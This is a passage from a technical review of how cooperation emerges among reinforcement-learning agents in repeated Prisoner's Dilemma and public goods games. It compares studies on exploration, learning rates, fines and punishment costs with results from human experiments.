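| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 31% | 27% | 68% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 38% | 8% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 39% | 20% | 80% |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 66% | 81% | 89% |
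| 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 60% | 91% | 88% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in every game except the first, and it is risk-dominant from the fourth row down. Neither condition was enough to make the Q-learners cooperate. With R = 40 and γ = 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the Q-learners 0.4%, equivalent to three or four fully cooperative runs in a thousand. The algorithms still generally cooperated more where the basin was smaller, but they needed a much smaller basin than people did. With 20 visits, cooperation exceeded 10% only where the basin was below about 0.2.

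The averages also hide large differences between runs of the same game. With R = 40 and γ = 0.90, the mean was 39% and the standard deviation across runs was 45 percentage points. The standard deviation would have been 49 points if every run had ended at exactly 0% or 100%, so most runs must have ended near one extreme or the other, and few near the average. These constants are in a bistable region, a range in which the same game and algorithm can settle into either of two lasting outcomes.

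With 20 visits, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With 1,000 visits, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people when γ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48, and these differences were statistically significant. In several other games, the extra exploration made the algorithms cooperate less.

The effect of a payoff therefore depends on how much the agents explore. At γ = 0.95, raising R from 32 to 40 increased cooperation by 18 percentage points with 20 visits and by 77 with 1,000. Neither effect could be inferred from the other alone.

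### The strategies behind the rates

At R = 48, raising γ from 0.90 to 0.95 lowered the Q-learners' cooperation from 66% to 60%, although a higher γ makes cooperation easier to sustain. The learned strategies explain the fall:

| Strategy (20 visits) | R = 40, γ = 0.90 | R = 48, γ = 0.90 | R = 48, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43% | 3% | 3% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18% | 15% | 10% |
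| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 8% | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| Cooperate only after mutual defection | 7% | 56% | 64% |
| Other | 18% | 7% | 10% |

Kasberger and colleagues call the strategy in the fifth row win-shift, lose-shift. Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so their cooperation rate is 50%. As γ rose, more agents learned it and fewer learned strategies that cooperate all the time.

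This is the alternating pattern that Komatsu found to be an equilibrium of the repeated Harmony game. It is never an equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma. After mutual defection, an agent that defects while its partner cooperates gets 50 instead of 48, and the pair returns to mutual defection one round later whether or not the agent defects.

The agents fail to learn this because some of their estimates are out of date. With R = 48 and γ = 0.90, alternating is worth 371 to an agent about to cooperate, and defecting instead would be worth 373. The agent estimates the value of defecting as 50 plus 0.9 times its table entry for the state that follows an exploitation. Once exploration has faded, the agent rarely visits that state. If the entry still dates from a period of constant mutual defection, it is about 25/(1 − 0.9) = 250, so defecting appears to be worth only 50 + 0.9 × 250 = 275. The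 agent therefore keeps cooperating and rarely gets a chance to correct the entry.

Alternation persists if this entry is too low by more than (T − R)/γ. At γ = 0.90, this threshold is 20 when R = 32, 11 when R = 40, and 2.2 when R = 48. A fine on every defection also lowers the threshold, so a fine just below T − R could make alternation more common. An experimenter who recorded only the cooperation rate would then see it level off near 50%.

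Kasberger and colleagues suggest that cooperation can start from mutual defection even if early experience favours defection, much as it does in the cycles of Q-learners without memory. If both agents' estimates for defecting fall below their estimates for cooperating at about the same time, they cooperate and receive R, which raises their estimates for cooperating. Whether both agents switch at about the same time is partly luck, which fits the large differences between runs.

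More exploration corrects outdated estimates. In the four games with γ of at least 0.90 and R of at least 40, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common strategy overall once each entry had at least 100 random visits. More exploration did not help when R was 32, and 92% of agents learned to always defect with γ = 0.95 and 1,000 visits. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium of that game, but an agent that exploits it gains 50 − 32 = 18 at once and loses at most 32 − 25 = 7 in the single round of punishment, so better estimates would lead agents away from win-stay, lose-shift.

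People reached similar or higher cooperation rates with different strategies. In the same four games, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger made up 83% to 95% of human strategies. The Q-learners almost never learned grim trigger when they trained with a single partner. When Kasberger and colleagues reshuffled partners within groups of ten, as laboratory experiments do, the alternating strategy disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative one. In these groups, cooperation stayed below 10% except when γ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. Training also took longer, which may explain part of the change.

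### Memory and learning rate

Longer memory had no consistent effect. With R = 48, γ = 0.90 and 20 visits, cooperation fell from 66% for agents that remembered one round to 59% for two and 52% for three. With 1,000 visits, a second round of memory raised cooperation from 81% to almost 100%. At γ = 0.75, the same change lowered it from 27% to 3%.

The learning rate α also had mixed effects. Across the four games with high γ and R, about 70% of agents learned to always defect when α was 0.05, compared with around 20% at higher rates. But in one of those games (R = 40, γ = 0.90), raising α from 0.15 to 0.25 cut cooperation from about 40% to 20%.

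Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, found that slow learning helped. Their pairs of Q-learners settled on win-stay, lose-shift when α was low and γ was high, and otherwise on always defecting. (They describe a low α as "strong memory", but they mean that old estimates fade slowly. Their agents remember only one round of play.)

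The two exploration schedules may explain the disagreement. Ding and colleagues kept a small exploration probability throughout, so slow learners had as long as they needed to learn. Kasberger and colleagues ended exploration, possibly before slow learners' estimates had caught up. After 20 updates, an entry's starting value still makes up 36% of the weight in its estimate at α = 0.05, compared with 4% at α = 0.15.

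### A frontier for Q-learners

Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a formula that separates games in which Q-learners cooperate from games in which they defect. The formula describes a population that mixes two strategies, grim trigger and always defect, where the strategy that earns more spreads. Always defect spreads when grim trigger's share of the population is below a tipping point, p\*, called the basin of always defect. Grim trigger spreads when its share is above p\*.

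Schaefer adds up the speed of growth over all shares above the tipping point, does the same for the speed of decline below it, and divides the first total by the second. The ratio simplifies to

(1 − p\*)³(1 + p\*) / [p\*³(2 − p\*)].

Cooperative strategies begin to appear when it approaches

γ/(1 − γ) × K(α) × ε,

where ε is the exploration probability and K(α) is a correction that Schaefer estimated from simulations for each learning rate. When K(α) × ε equals 1, the basin has to be smaller than 0.50 at γ = 0.50, 0.40 at γ = 0.75, 0.31 at γ = 0.90 and 0.25 at γ = 0.95. Risk dominance, by contrast, requires a basin below 0.50 at every γ.

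In the running example with γ = 0.50, a fine of 0.25 leaves the basin at 0.60, on the defecting side of this frontier. A fine of 0.50 shrinks it to 0.33, on the cooperative side. A different learning rate or exploration probability would move the frontier and change the required fine.

The frontier held for both optimistic and pessimistic initial estimates, but Schaefer tested only constant exploration, with α and ε between 0.01 and 0.1. The frontier does not transfer directly to other learners. When R = 40 and γ = 0.75, the basin of 0.27 is well inside the uncorrected limit of 0.40, yet Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners hardly ever cooperated. Those learners had a learning rate outside Schaefer's range and explored less over time, so they would need a different correction.

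The definition of cooperation differs too. Schaefer counts a pair of strategies as cooperative if it restores cooperation after mutual defection and rules out lasting exploitation. A pair that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore qualifies, while a pair playing grim trigger does not.

Schaefer also compared Q-learners with people and found correlations above 0.8 between their cooperation rates in similar games. In the twelve games above, the correlation between people and the Q-learners with 20 visits is 0.87. But those Q-learners cooperated 29 percentage points less than people on average, so a penalty large enough for people may be too small for algorithms.

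### Isolated regions of cooperation

Early experiments with neural networks suggested that small changes in hyperparameters could reverse the outcome. In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden (2022) trained pairs of agents on the running example with different learning rates and values of γ. They used deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table of estimates with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method.

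When agents could see the whole history of a 100-round game, DQN agents learned to always defect and PPO agents defected most of the time. Ending each game at a random round made no difference. This is not very surprising, because the games still could not exceed 100 rounds. An agent that can count the rounds gains by defecting in round 100, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

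Once the agents saw only recent rounds, they cooperated at a few combinations of learning rate and γ. PPO agents that saw one round cooperated with each other at a learning rate of 0.000001 and γ = 0.9. At 0.00001, with the same γ, one agent learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect, so both mostly defected. DQN agents that saw five rounds became moderately cooperative in a small region around a learning rate of 0.00005 and γ = 0.8.

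Barnett and Burden called these regions "oases". But they appear to show only one trained pair for each combination of settings, so some of the sharp boundaries may be due to the random seed rather than the learning rate. This is a serious possibility because results varied widely between runs in the later Q-learning experiments.

Barnett and Burden tested more directly whether agents need to learn reciprocity first. Before pairing the agents, they trained each one against an opponent that played tit-for-tat and then, from a random round, defected forever. PPO agents pretrained this way then cooperated about 90% of the time, although they did not keep playing tit-for-tat. DQN agents still defected more often than they cooperated. Pretraining against plain tit-for-tat taught the DQN agents to cooperate unconditionally, but their cooperation collapsed almost as soon as they were paired.

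### Does exploration help or harm cooperation?

Two papers that first appeared in January 2026 report apparently opposite effects of exploration on cooperation. Weng and Lee found that exploration breaks cooperation, while Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, found that a moderate amount of exploration can make cooperation the only stable outcome.

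Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a grid and had each play its four neighbours. A single DQN chose every agent's actions and learned from everyone's experience. The agents favoured the action with the higher estimated value, and a temperature parameter controlled how strongly. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature during training and ran every combination of settings with 30 seeds.

The experiments varied the gain from defecting, keeping it the same whether the other agent cooperated (T − R) or defected (P − S). The largest gain at which the agents still cooperated more than 55% of the time fell steadily as early exploration increased. A fine on every defection lowers this gain, so these results imply that agents that explore more early on need a larger fine to keep cooperating at that rate.

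Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which has to learn from agents in different surroundings and from observations whose meaning can change over time. For example, four defecting neighbours may be exploring at random early in training but may have settled on defection later. When Weng and Lee added the current temperature and the stage of training to each agent's observations, cooperation no longer declined with exploration. The evidence on sharing itself is weaker, because splitting the population into ten groups, each with its own network, prevented a steady decline, but these agents cooperated much less to begin with.

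Geng and colleagues studied two agents that learn separately. Their game starts in a prosperous state with T = 5, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −1. Any defection moves the agents to a degraded state, in which both earn nothing. The environment then has a 5% chance of recovering each round, so recovery takes 20 rounds on average.

Their agents receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, and a parameter η sets its size. Let z be the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. In suitable units of time, z changes at the rate

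(value of cooperating − value of defecting) − ηz.

The second term pulls every preference back towards even odds, so a strong preference lasts only if a large difference in value supports it.

In this game, cooperating is worth 1 less than defecting against a partner that always defects, but about 24 more against one that always cooperates (with γ = 0.9), because a defection would end the prosperous state. A moderate η can therefore erode the preference for defection while leaving the preference for cooperation almost intact.

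For η = 0.5, the equation gives two stable outcomes, one with about 13% cooperation and the other with almost 100%. Each attracts about half of the starting points. For η = 1.5, the low-cooperation outcome disappears and every starting point leads to cooperation. At η = 5.5, the agents explore too much. Random defections interrupt the prosperous state so often that it loses most of its value, and the agents cooperate only about 51% of the time. A fine above 1 could also remove the low-cooperation outcome, because cooperating would then be worth more than defecting, even against a defector.

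The papers differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Weng and Lee | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 900 agents sharing one network | Two separate agents |
| Values of actions | Estimated from noisy experience | Exact in the equations |
| Exploration | Decreases during training | Constant |
| Cost of defecting | Neighbours may respond | Environment degrades for 20 rounds on average |
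| Result with little exploration | Mostly cooperation | Cooperation or defection, depending on the start |

The difference most relevant to the mechanism described above is how agents obtain their values. Early defections do lasting harm when they leave estimates that are too low. Geng and colleagues assume in their equations that estimates adjust fully before behaviour changes, so such errors cannot build up. Their environment also gives agents a strong incentive to cooperate without either having to learn reciprocity. In Weng and Lee's main experiment, agents with little exploration already cooperated, so exploration had no defecting outcome to remove.

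Neither paper changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. In both papers, a high level of exploration reduced cooperation.

### Unequal learning rates

The experiments so far mostly gave all agents the same hyperparameters. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, showed that differences between agents can decide the outcome. In their game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. Each of the 2,500 agents has two probabilities of cooperating, one for after its partner cooperated (its reciprocity) and one for after its partner defected (its forgiveness). At every step, all the agents adjust both probabilities in the direction that most increases their average payoff against the population.

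When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When Wolfe and Plotkin instead drew the rates uniformly between 0.01 and 0.39, keeping the average at 0.2, the population approached generous tit-for-tat. Agents playing this strategy almost always return cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgive about half of all defections.

An agent gains by cooperating more only if its partners respond strongly enough. Suppose a partner is 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Each extra act of cooperation then lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 and raises it by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 through the partner's response, so the agent does better to cooperate less. The difference has to exceed 50 percentage points, which is the payoff the agent gives up by cooperating (0.5) divided by the payoff it receives when its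 partner cooperates (1).

At first the starting strategies are random and most partners respond too weakly, so every agent becomes less forgiving and less reciprocal. Fast learners soon defect almost unconditionally. The remaining agents then gain mainly by becoming less forgiving. They rarely meet cooperation, so they have little reason to change how they respond to it. Slow learners that started with high reciprocity still have most of it by then. They reward one another's cooperation, which gradually makes cooperating worthwhile for everyone else. If all the agents learn at the same speed, too little reciprocity survives the first phase for this to happen.

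To check whether this phase was decisive, Wolfe and Plotkin gave all agents the same low learning rate after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had started with unequal rates still reached generous tit-for-tat. Introducing unequal rates only at that point did not bring a population that had started with equal rates to the same outcome.

Greater variation in learning rates also lowered the benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperation emerged, though at some low ratios no amount of variation produced cooperation. The boundary was sharp in populations of 1,000, but in populations of 10 the outcome varied between runs across much of the range.

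A fine on every defection raises the same benefit-to-cost ratio. An agent that cooperates avoids the fine, so a fine of 0.1 reduces the net cost of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the ratio from 2 to 2.5. A population with more varied learning rates would therefore need a smaller fine where cooperation is close to the boundary.

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents calculate the best direction of change exactly, so they avoid the estimation errors that affect Q-learners. Noise can substitute for unequal learning rates in this model. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to each update, a large population with equal learning rates also reached a strategy close to generous tit-for-tat. Two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection.

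## Fines and punishment costs that agents impose on each other

When agents fine each other, the effect of the fine f and the punishment cost c depends on who punishes, who bears the cost and where the fine goes, and these rules differ between studies. Tang and colleagues gave every agent a fixed rule for punishing defectors. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, had cooperators punish at random. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, let agents learn when to punish and gave them the fines.

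| | Who punishes | Do agents learn to punish? | Who pays c | Who receives f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Every agent | No | Every agent | Nobody |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cooperators, 20% of the time | No | Cooperators | Nobody |
| Schmid and colleagues | Any agent | Yes | Nobody | The punisher |

### A grid of fines and costs

Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, a method by Tang and colleagues, first teaches each agent to recognise defection. The agent trains a neural network to predict which action by another agent would harm its own reward most. The network gives each possible action a probability, and the agent treats an action as a defection if its probability is higher than an even split would give. The agent applies the full punishment to the action that the network rates most harmful and a weaker punishment to milder defections.

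At first the agent punishes every defection. It then divides play into windows of equal length and checks whether the other agent defected less often in each window than in the one before. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of past windows in which punishment failed, so after three failures in ten windows it is 70%. The agent learns only how to act in the game itself, so it can't learn to stop punishing, even though punishing lowers its reward.

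In the public goods game, each of five agents has an endowment of 1 and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies contributions by 3 and splits them equally, so a contributor gets back 3/5 = 0.6 of its own contribution and loses 0.4. If all four others punish a defector at full strength, the defector loses 4f. Contributing is the better choice when

3/5 − 1 + 4f > 0, which means f > 0.1.

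The cost c does not appear in this condition because, in the derivation, an agent spends the same amount on punishing others whether or not it contributes. The cost therefore lowers the reward from both choices equally, and the peer fine works like an outside fine of 4f.

Tang and colleagues tested every combination of f and c from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1, which makes 225 cells, with five seeds each.

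| Fine | Does contributing pay, by the formula? | Costs at which cooperation was full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | None |
| 0.1 | Exactly break-even | None |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 1.4 | Yes | All |

Tang and colleagues describe these results as highly consistent with the derivation, and most of the grid is. But according to the formula, the cost c should have no effect, and at f = 0.2 cooperation was lower than predicted in the ten cells where c was 0.5 or more. They attribute this to weak deterrence combined with a high cost that makes cooperation harder to learn.

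The sizes of the rewards make this plausible. At f = 0.2, contributing yields 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 more reward than defecting. At c = 1.4, an agent that punishes four defectors loses 5.6 in the same round, and this loss varies with what the others do. The agent has to detect an advantage of 0.4 among much larger swings in its reward. At f = 0.3, the advantage doubles to 0.8.

If agents punish with probability q, the condition becomes qf > 0.1, so they have to punish more than half of all defections at f = 0.2 and more than a third at f = 0.3. When agents learn slowly, the punishment rule counts early punishments as failures and lowers q, which could take the expected fine below 0.1. A plot of q over time in the ten failed cells would show whether this happened.

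An effect of c therefore appears at only one value of the fine. All 165 cells with fines of 0.4 or more gave the same result, and the grid included no fines between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.2 and 0.3.

Tang and colleagues report no sweep for the four grid-world games. They used one fine per game and set the cost of punishing equal to it. The values were 1.1 in the Coin Game, 2.1 in a game about clearing snow, 0.4 in a Stag Hunt and 0.7 in a foraging game. They chose the fines to offset the gain from defecting. In the Coin Game, 1.1 is slightly more than the 1 point an agent gets for taking its partner's coin. In the four-agent Stag Hunt, three fines of 0.4 add up to 1.2, slightly more than the 1 point for catching a hare alone. The agents cooperated well in all four games, but because each game had only one fine and an equal cost, the results don't show how much either could change before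 cooperation fell.

Tang and colleagues show that agents have to fine the right actions. When they replaced the trained network with a random one, the collective reward in the Coin Game fell from 24.6 to 0.01, with the fine and cost unchanged. Punishing with a constant probability of 1 instead of the adaptive probability made almost no difference when the agents played each other.

The built-in rule also removes second-order free-riding. Tang and colleagues gave agents trained with several standard learning algorithms a punishment action that they had to learn to use. In the Coin Game, most never learned to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins. The finding that f = 0.3 is enough at any cost up to 1.4 therefore applies to agents that are already committed to punishing.

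### When the cost falls on cooperators

Zhao and colleagues placed 10,000 Q-learners on a 100 × 100 grid. Each agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, with T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1. Its state was the number of cooperators among its neighbours and itself, from 0 to 5. In every round, each cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours. Each punishment reduced the cooperator's payoff by c and the defector's by f. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor γ was 0.9, and agents explored in 1% of rounds. Each population played at least 10 million rounds before Zhao and colleagues measured cooperation.

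Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When the punishment cost c was low, cooperation rose smoothly with the fine. At c = 0.4, it jumped between fines of 0.62 and 0.63. With fines of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, cooperation started near one half and declined to almost nothing. With fines of 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65, it also declined at first but then recovered and settled at a high level.

Below the jump, the population cooperated far less than it did with no punishment, because cooperators must punish and can avoid the cost only by defecting. At c = 0.4, a cooperator loses an expected 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 by punishing each defecting neighbour, which raises its loss from cooperating with a defector from 0.1 to 0.18. If the fine is 0.2, the defector loses an expected 0.04 in the same encounter, half of what the cooperator loses by punishing.

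In Tang and colleagues' derivation, by contrast, defectors also bear the cost of punishing, so agents can't avoid it by defecting. This probably explains much of why a cost of 1.4 did so little damage in their grid, while a cost of 0.4 eliminated cooperation here at moderate fines.

The formulas for a single pair suggest where the jump might occur, although Zhao and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves. Because cooperators punish 20% of the time, the expected fine is 0.2f and the expected cost is 0.2c. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the one-round game when 0.2f exceeds T − R = 0.1, which means a fine above 0.5. It is risk-dominant when

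0.2f > T + P − R − S + 0.2c = 0.2 + 0.08,

which means a fine above 1.4. The jump, between 0.62 and 0.63, is a little above the equilibrium threshold and less than half the risk-dominance threshold.

Neither threshold predicts the agents' behaviour well. The equilibrium threshold is the same for every c, but their behaviour changed a lot with c. The risk-dominance condition does depend on c, but no positive c satisfies it at f = 1, and the population still reached high cooperation at f = 1 and c = 0.2. The agents also play repeatedly with γ = 0.9, which is more than high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium without any fine. This fits the 47% baseline, which the one-round thresholds cannot explain.

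### Two lasting outcomes with the same constants

Zhao and colleagues show two populations with the same constants, f = 1 and c = 0.525. One ended in almost full cooperation and the other in almost full defection.

A population of cooperators and a population of defectors can both last because an agent that switches strategy in either one gets a lower average reward in a single round. A lone cooperator among four defectors loses 0.4 in the game and an expected 0.42 on punishment, for a total of −0.82, compared with 0 if it defects. A lone defector among four cooperators earns 4.4 in the game and loses an expected 0.8 in fines, for a total of 3.6, compared with 4 if it cooperates.

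Which outcome a population reaches depends on whether clusters of cooperators form. Zhao and colleagues tracked the average Q-tables in a population that ended in cooperation. The agents had no clear preference at first, then came to prefer defection in all six states, and the number of cooperators fell. Later, they came to prefer cooperation in every state with at least two cooperators, counting the agent itself, but still preferred defection in states with one or none.

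These preferences allow a cluster to grow. A defector next to the straight edge of a cluster has one cooperating neighbour and prefers to defect. If it cooperates while exploring, it counts two cooperators, its neighbour and itself, and prefers to keep cooperating. The defector beside it, also at the edge, now has two cooperating neighbours and tends to start cooperating too. Far from any cluster, an agent that cooperates by chance counts only itself and goes back to defecting. When Zhao and colleagues started a population with a round patch of cooperators surrounded by defectors (f = 1, c = 0.5), the patch kept expanding.

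The agents cooperate even when fewer of their neighbours cooperate than immediate rewards would justify. With f = 1 and c = 0.525, cooperating gives a higher reward than defecting in a single round only if at least three of the four neighbours cooperate. But with γ = 0.9, an agent can gain by giving up some reward now to keep its neighbours cooperating.

Zhao and colleagues compare this process to droplets forming in a cooling gas, which evaporate unless they are large enough to keep growing. Whether any cluster survives the decline depends on chance early on, and the constants change the odds. This is also a reason to treat the interval from 0.62 to 0.63 with caution. The time series appear to show one run for each fine, and with other seeds the jump could occur elsewhere in the bistable region.

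The result can also depend on the population's history, an effect physicists call hysteresis. Keeping f at 1, Zhao and colleagues gradually raised c from 0 to 1 and then lowered it. Over part of the range, the same value of c gave high cooperation while c was rising and almost none while it was falling. When most agents cooperate, there are few defectors to punish, so agents incur little punishment cost and cooperation can survive a large increase in c. Once cooperation has collapsed, any agent that tries cooperating is surrounded by defectors and incurs the full cost, so c has to fall well below the value at which cooperation collapsed before it returns.

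Zhao and colleagues demonstrated hysteresis only for the cost. The fine probably behaves similarly, since raising it also takes the population through a bistable region. In that case a designer who starts with a high fine could later reduce it to a level that would never have produced cooperation from the start. (Detecting this requires a sweep in both directions, which needs a different design from a set of fresh runs.)

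The bistable region appears only when the cost of punishing is high enough. At low costs, cooperators increase from the start, without the initial decline that clusters must otherwise survive. A sweep over f at a single low cost would therefore miss both the jump and the range in which punishment does harm.

### Paying the fine to the punisher

Schmid and colleagues tried to remove the cost of punishing. In each round of their game, an agent chooses whether to cooperate and, at the same time, may name one of its partner's actions to penalise. If the partner takes that action, the partner loses f and the agent receives it. The agent loses nothing if it guesses wrong, so agents have no reason to leave punishing to others.

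The drawback is that an agent can earn just as much by penalising cooperation as by penalising defection. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, so before fines, defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating. If both agents cooperate and choose to penalise defection, neither collects anything, and either could earn the fine f by penalising cooperation instead. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium of the one-round game, however large the fine.

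With any fine f above 0.5, the only equilibrium is for each agent to cooperate half the time and penalise defection with probability 1/2 + 1/(4f). For a fine of 2, that probability is 62.5%. Raising the fine changes how often agents penalise each action but leaves cooperation at 50%.

The learning agents did much better than this. With a fine of 2, pairs of Q-learners without memory learned full mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaged over 100 runs. Without penalties, some runs ended in mutual defection. Penalties also brought agents close to the best possible total in Chicken. They could add little in the Stag Hunt, where Q-learners already earned nearly the maximum. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that their game has no stable equilibrium and suggest that the agents settled on cooperation because exploration faded. If so, agents that kept exploring might eventually discover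 that they can profit from penalising cooperators.

Schmid and colleagues chose the fine by sweeping a penalty value p from −5 to 10, with 25 runs for each value in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A negative p is a penalty, so p = −2 corresponds to f = 2. They found that −2 gave the best results in all three games and used it for the main comparison. When p is positive, the agent that guesses correctly rewards its partner instead. Learning was less stable with positive values, with more cooperation at some and little or none at others.

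The sign of p matters for anyone repeating the sweep. The paper's reward formula uses the absolute value of p, which would make p = 2 and p = −2 identical. But the text describes one as a reward and the other as a punishment, so the program presumably kept the sign of p.

Schmid and colleagues also tested larger groups in a public goods game that doubles contributions. In each round, agents could penalise one randomly chosen partner.

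| Number of agents | Fines tested |
|---|---|
| 32 | 20, 40, 70 |
| 64 | 50, 100, 160 |
| 128 | 60, 150, 300 |

Cooperation exceeded 90% at all three group sizes, compared with low and unstable cooperation without penalties. Higher fines gave more cooperation.

The severity of these fines is unclear because the printed formula and the reward plots don't match. By the formula, an agent loses slightly less than 1 point per round by contributing, so even the smallest fine is more than 20 times the gain from defecting. But the formula also limits the group's total reward to 32, 64 or 128, while the axes of the plots extend to 1,000, 3,500 and 16,000, which are close to the squares of the group sizes. If the program multiplied all rewards by the number of agents, an agent would have lost 30, 62 or 126 points by contributing, and the fines would have been about 0.5 to 2.5 times that loss.

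The payments did solve second-order free-riding, because they gave agents a selfish reason to penalise. In groups of 16 where only some agents could penalise, those agents earned more late in training than the others, whatever the proportion of each.

Tang and colleagues included this method in their comparisons in richer environments, including snow-clearing, Stag Hunt and foraging games. Its agents pursued income from penalties, neglected the game, and earned lower collective rewards than ordinary independent learners. Pursuing penalty income competes less with playing the game well in a one-round matrix game, because an agent can guess its partner's action and still choose its own freely.

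Paying punishers made cooperation less stable in an experiment with people, too. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports an experiment with 950 participants in which one person decided whether to keep $20 or split it equally with another. A third person could remove $5 or $10 from the first person's share, whatever the first person had chosen. Some participants learned in advance that this punisher would receive a bonus for punishing. When punishers profit either way, people have less reason to expect that sharing will protect them.

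The payment can instead depend on defection. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simulates punishers who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors and recover what the defectors took from them. These punishers did better than ones who recovered nothing. Because they collect no payment from cooperators, they don't have the incentive found in Schmid and colleagues' game.

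### Human experiments on the ratio of fine to cost

Economists had varied the size of fines relative to their cost in experiments with people well before these studies. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, had 120 students play a public goods game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the common pot paid each member 0.4 tokens. After seeing the contributions, students could buy punishment points for 1 token each. Each point took 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from its target, depending on the treatment. Another treatment had no punishment.

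Because the students knew which round was the last, the standard prediction for selfish players is that nobody punishes or contributes in any round, whatever the ratio. The students behaved quite differently:

| Fine-to-cost ratio | Average contribution | Contribution, rounds 6–10 | Lowest and highest group average | Average payoff | Payoff, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 and 7.9 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
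| 1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 2.1 and 15.6 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 5.3 and 19.3 | 23.9 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.6 and 19.3 | 26.2 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 10.5 and 19.4 | 28.1 | 29.1 |

The payoff is 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. Contributions declined over time at a ratio of 1, stayed roughly level at 2 and increased at 3 and 4. Total payoffs were significantly higher than without punishment only at ratios of 3 and 4.

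The ratio determines how much a group has to spend to deter a free-rider. Withholding all 20 tokens gains a student 12. To cancel this gain at a ratio of 1, the other three have to buy 12 points, or 4 each. At a ratio of 4, one point each is enough. Over the first five rounds, students bought 230 points in total at a ratio of 1 but only 70 at a ratio of 4, probably because there was less free-riding to punish.

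Each treatment had only six groups, and they differed widely. At a ratio of 2, one group contributed 5.3 tokens on average and another 19.3, both far from the treatment average of 11.8. Q-learners vary similarly between runs of the same game, but six groups are too few to show whether people also settle into two distinct outcomes.

Weak punishment did less harm among these students than in Zhao and colleagues' simulations. At a ratio of 1, payoffs over the ten rounds were slightly lower than without punishment, but contributions were higher. The students could choose not to punish, whereas Zhao and colleagues' cooperators had to keep punishing.

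Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, separately varied the cost of punishing and the size of the fine with an unusually broad group of participants. Cooperation lasted only when punishing cost little and the fine was large. They concluded that whether people punish depends strongly on the ratio of the cost to the fine.

Using the ratio of fine to cost makes sense when punishers can choose how much to punish. Buying one point that costs 2 and takes 6 is the same as buying two points that cost 1 and take 3, so doubling both constants changes little more than the unit. When each act of punishment has a fixed size, the ratio is not enough. In the running example with cooperators as punishers, cooperation is risk-dominant when f > 3 + c. A fine of 6 and a cost of 1 meet this condition, but a fine of 3 and a cost of 0.5 do not, even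 though both ratios are 6. The human results therefore do not justify reporting only f/c for learning agents.

Egas and Riedl also found that payoffs were lowest where punishment kept cooperation going, because punishment destroyed more earnings than cooperation added. Nikiforakis and Normann found the highest payoffs in the treatments with the most cooperation. Part of the difference may come from timing. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, punishment lowered payoffs in the first round. Cumulative payoffs overtook those of the groups without punishment in round 4 at a ratio of 4, in round 7 at a ratio of 3, and only in the last two rounds at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 1, they never caught up. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also note that earnings under peer punishment often start low and rise over time. A short experiment can therefore make punishment look wasteful when a longer one would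 not. The same can happen with learning agents if the experimenter includes rewards from early training.

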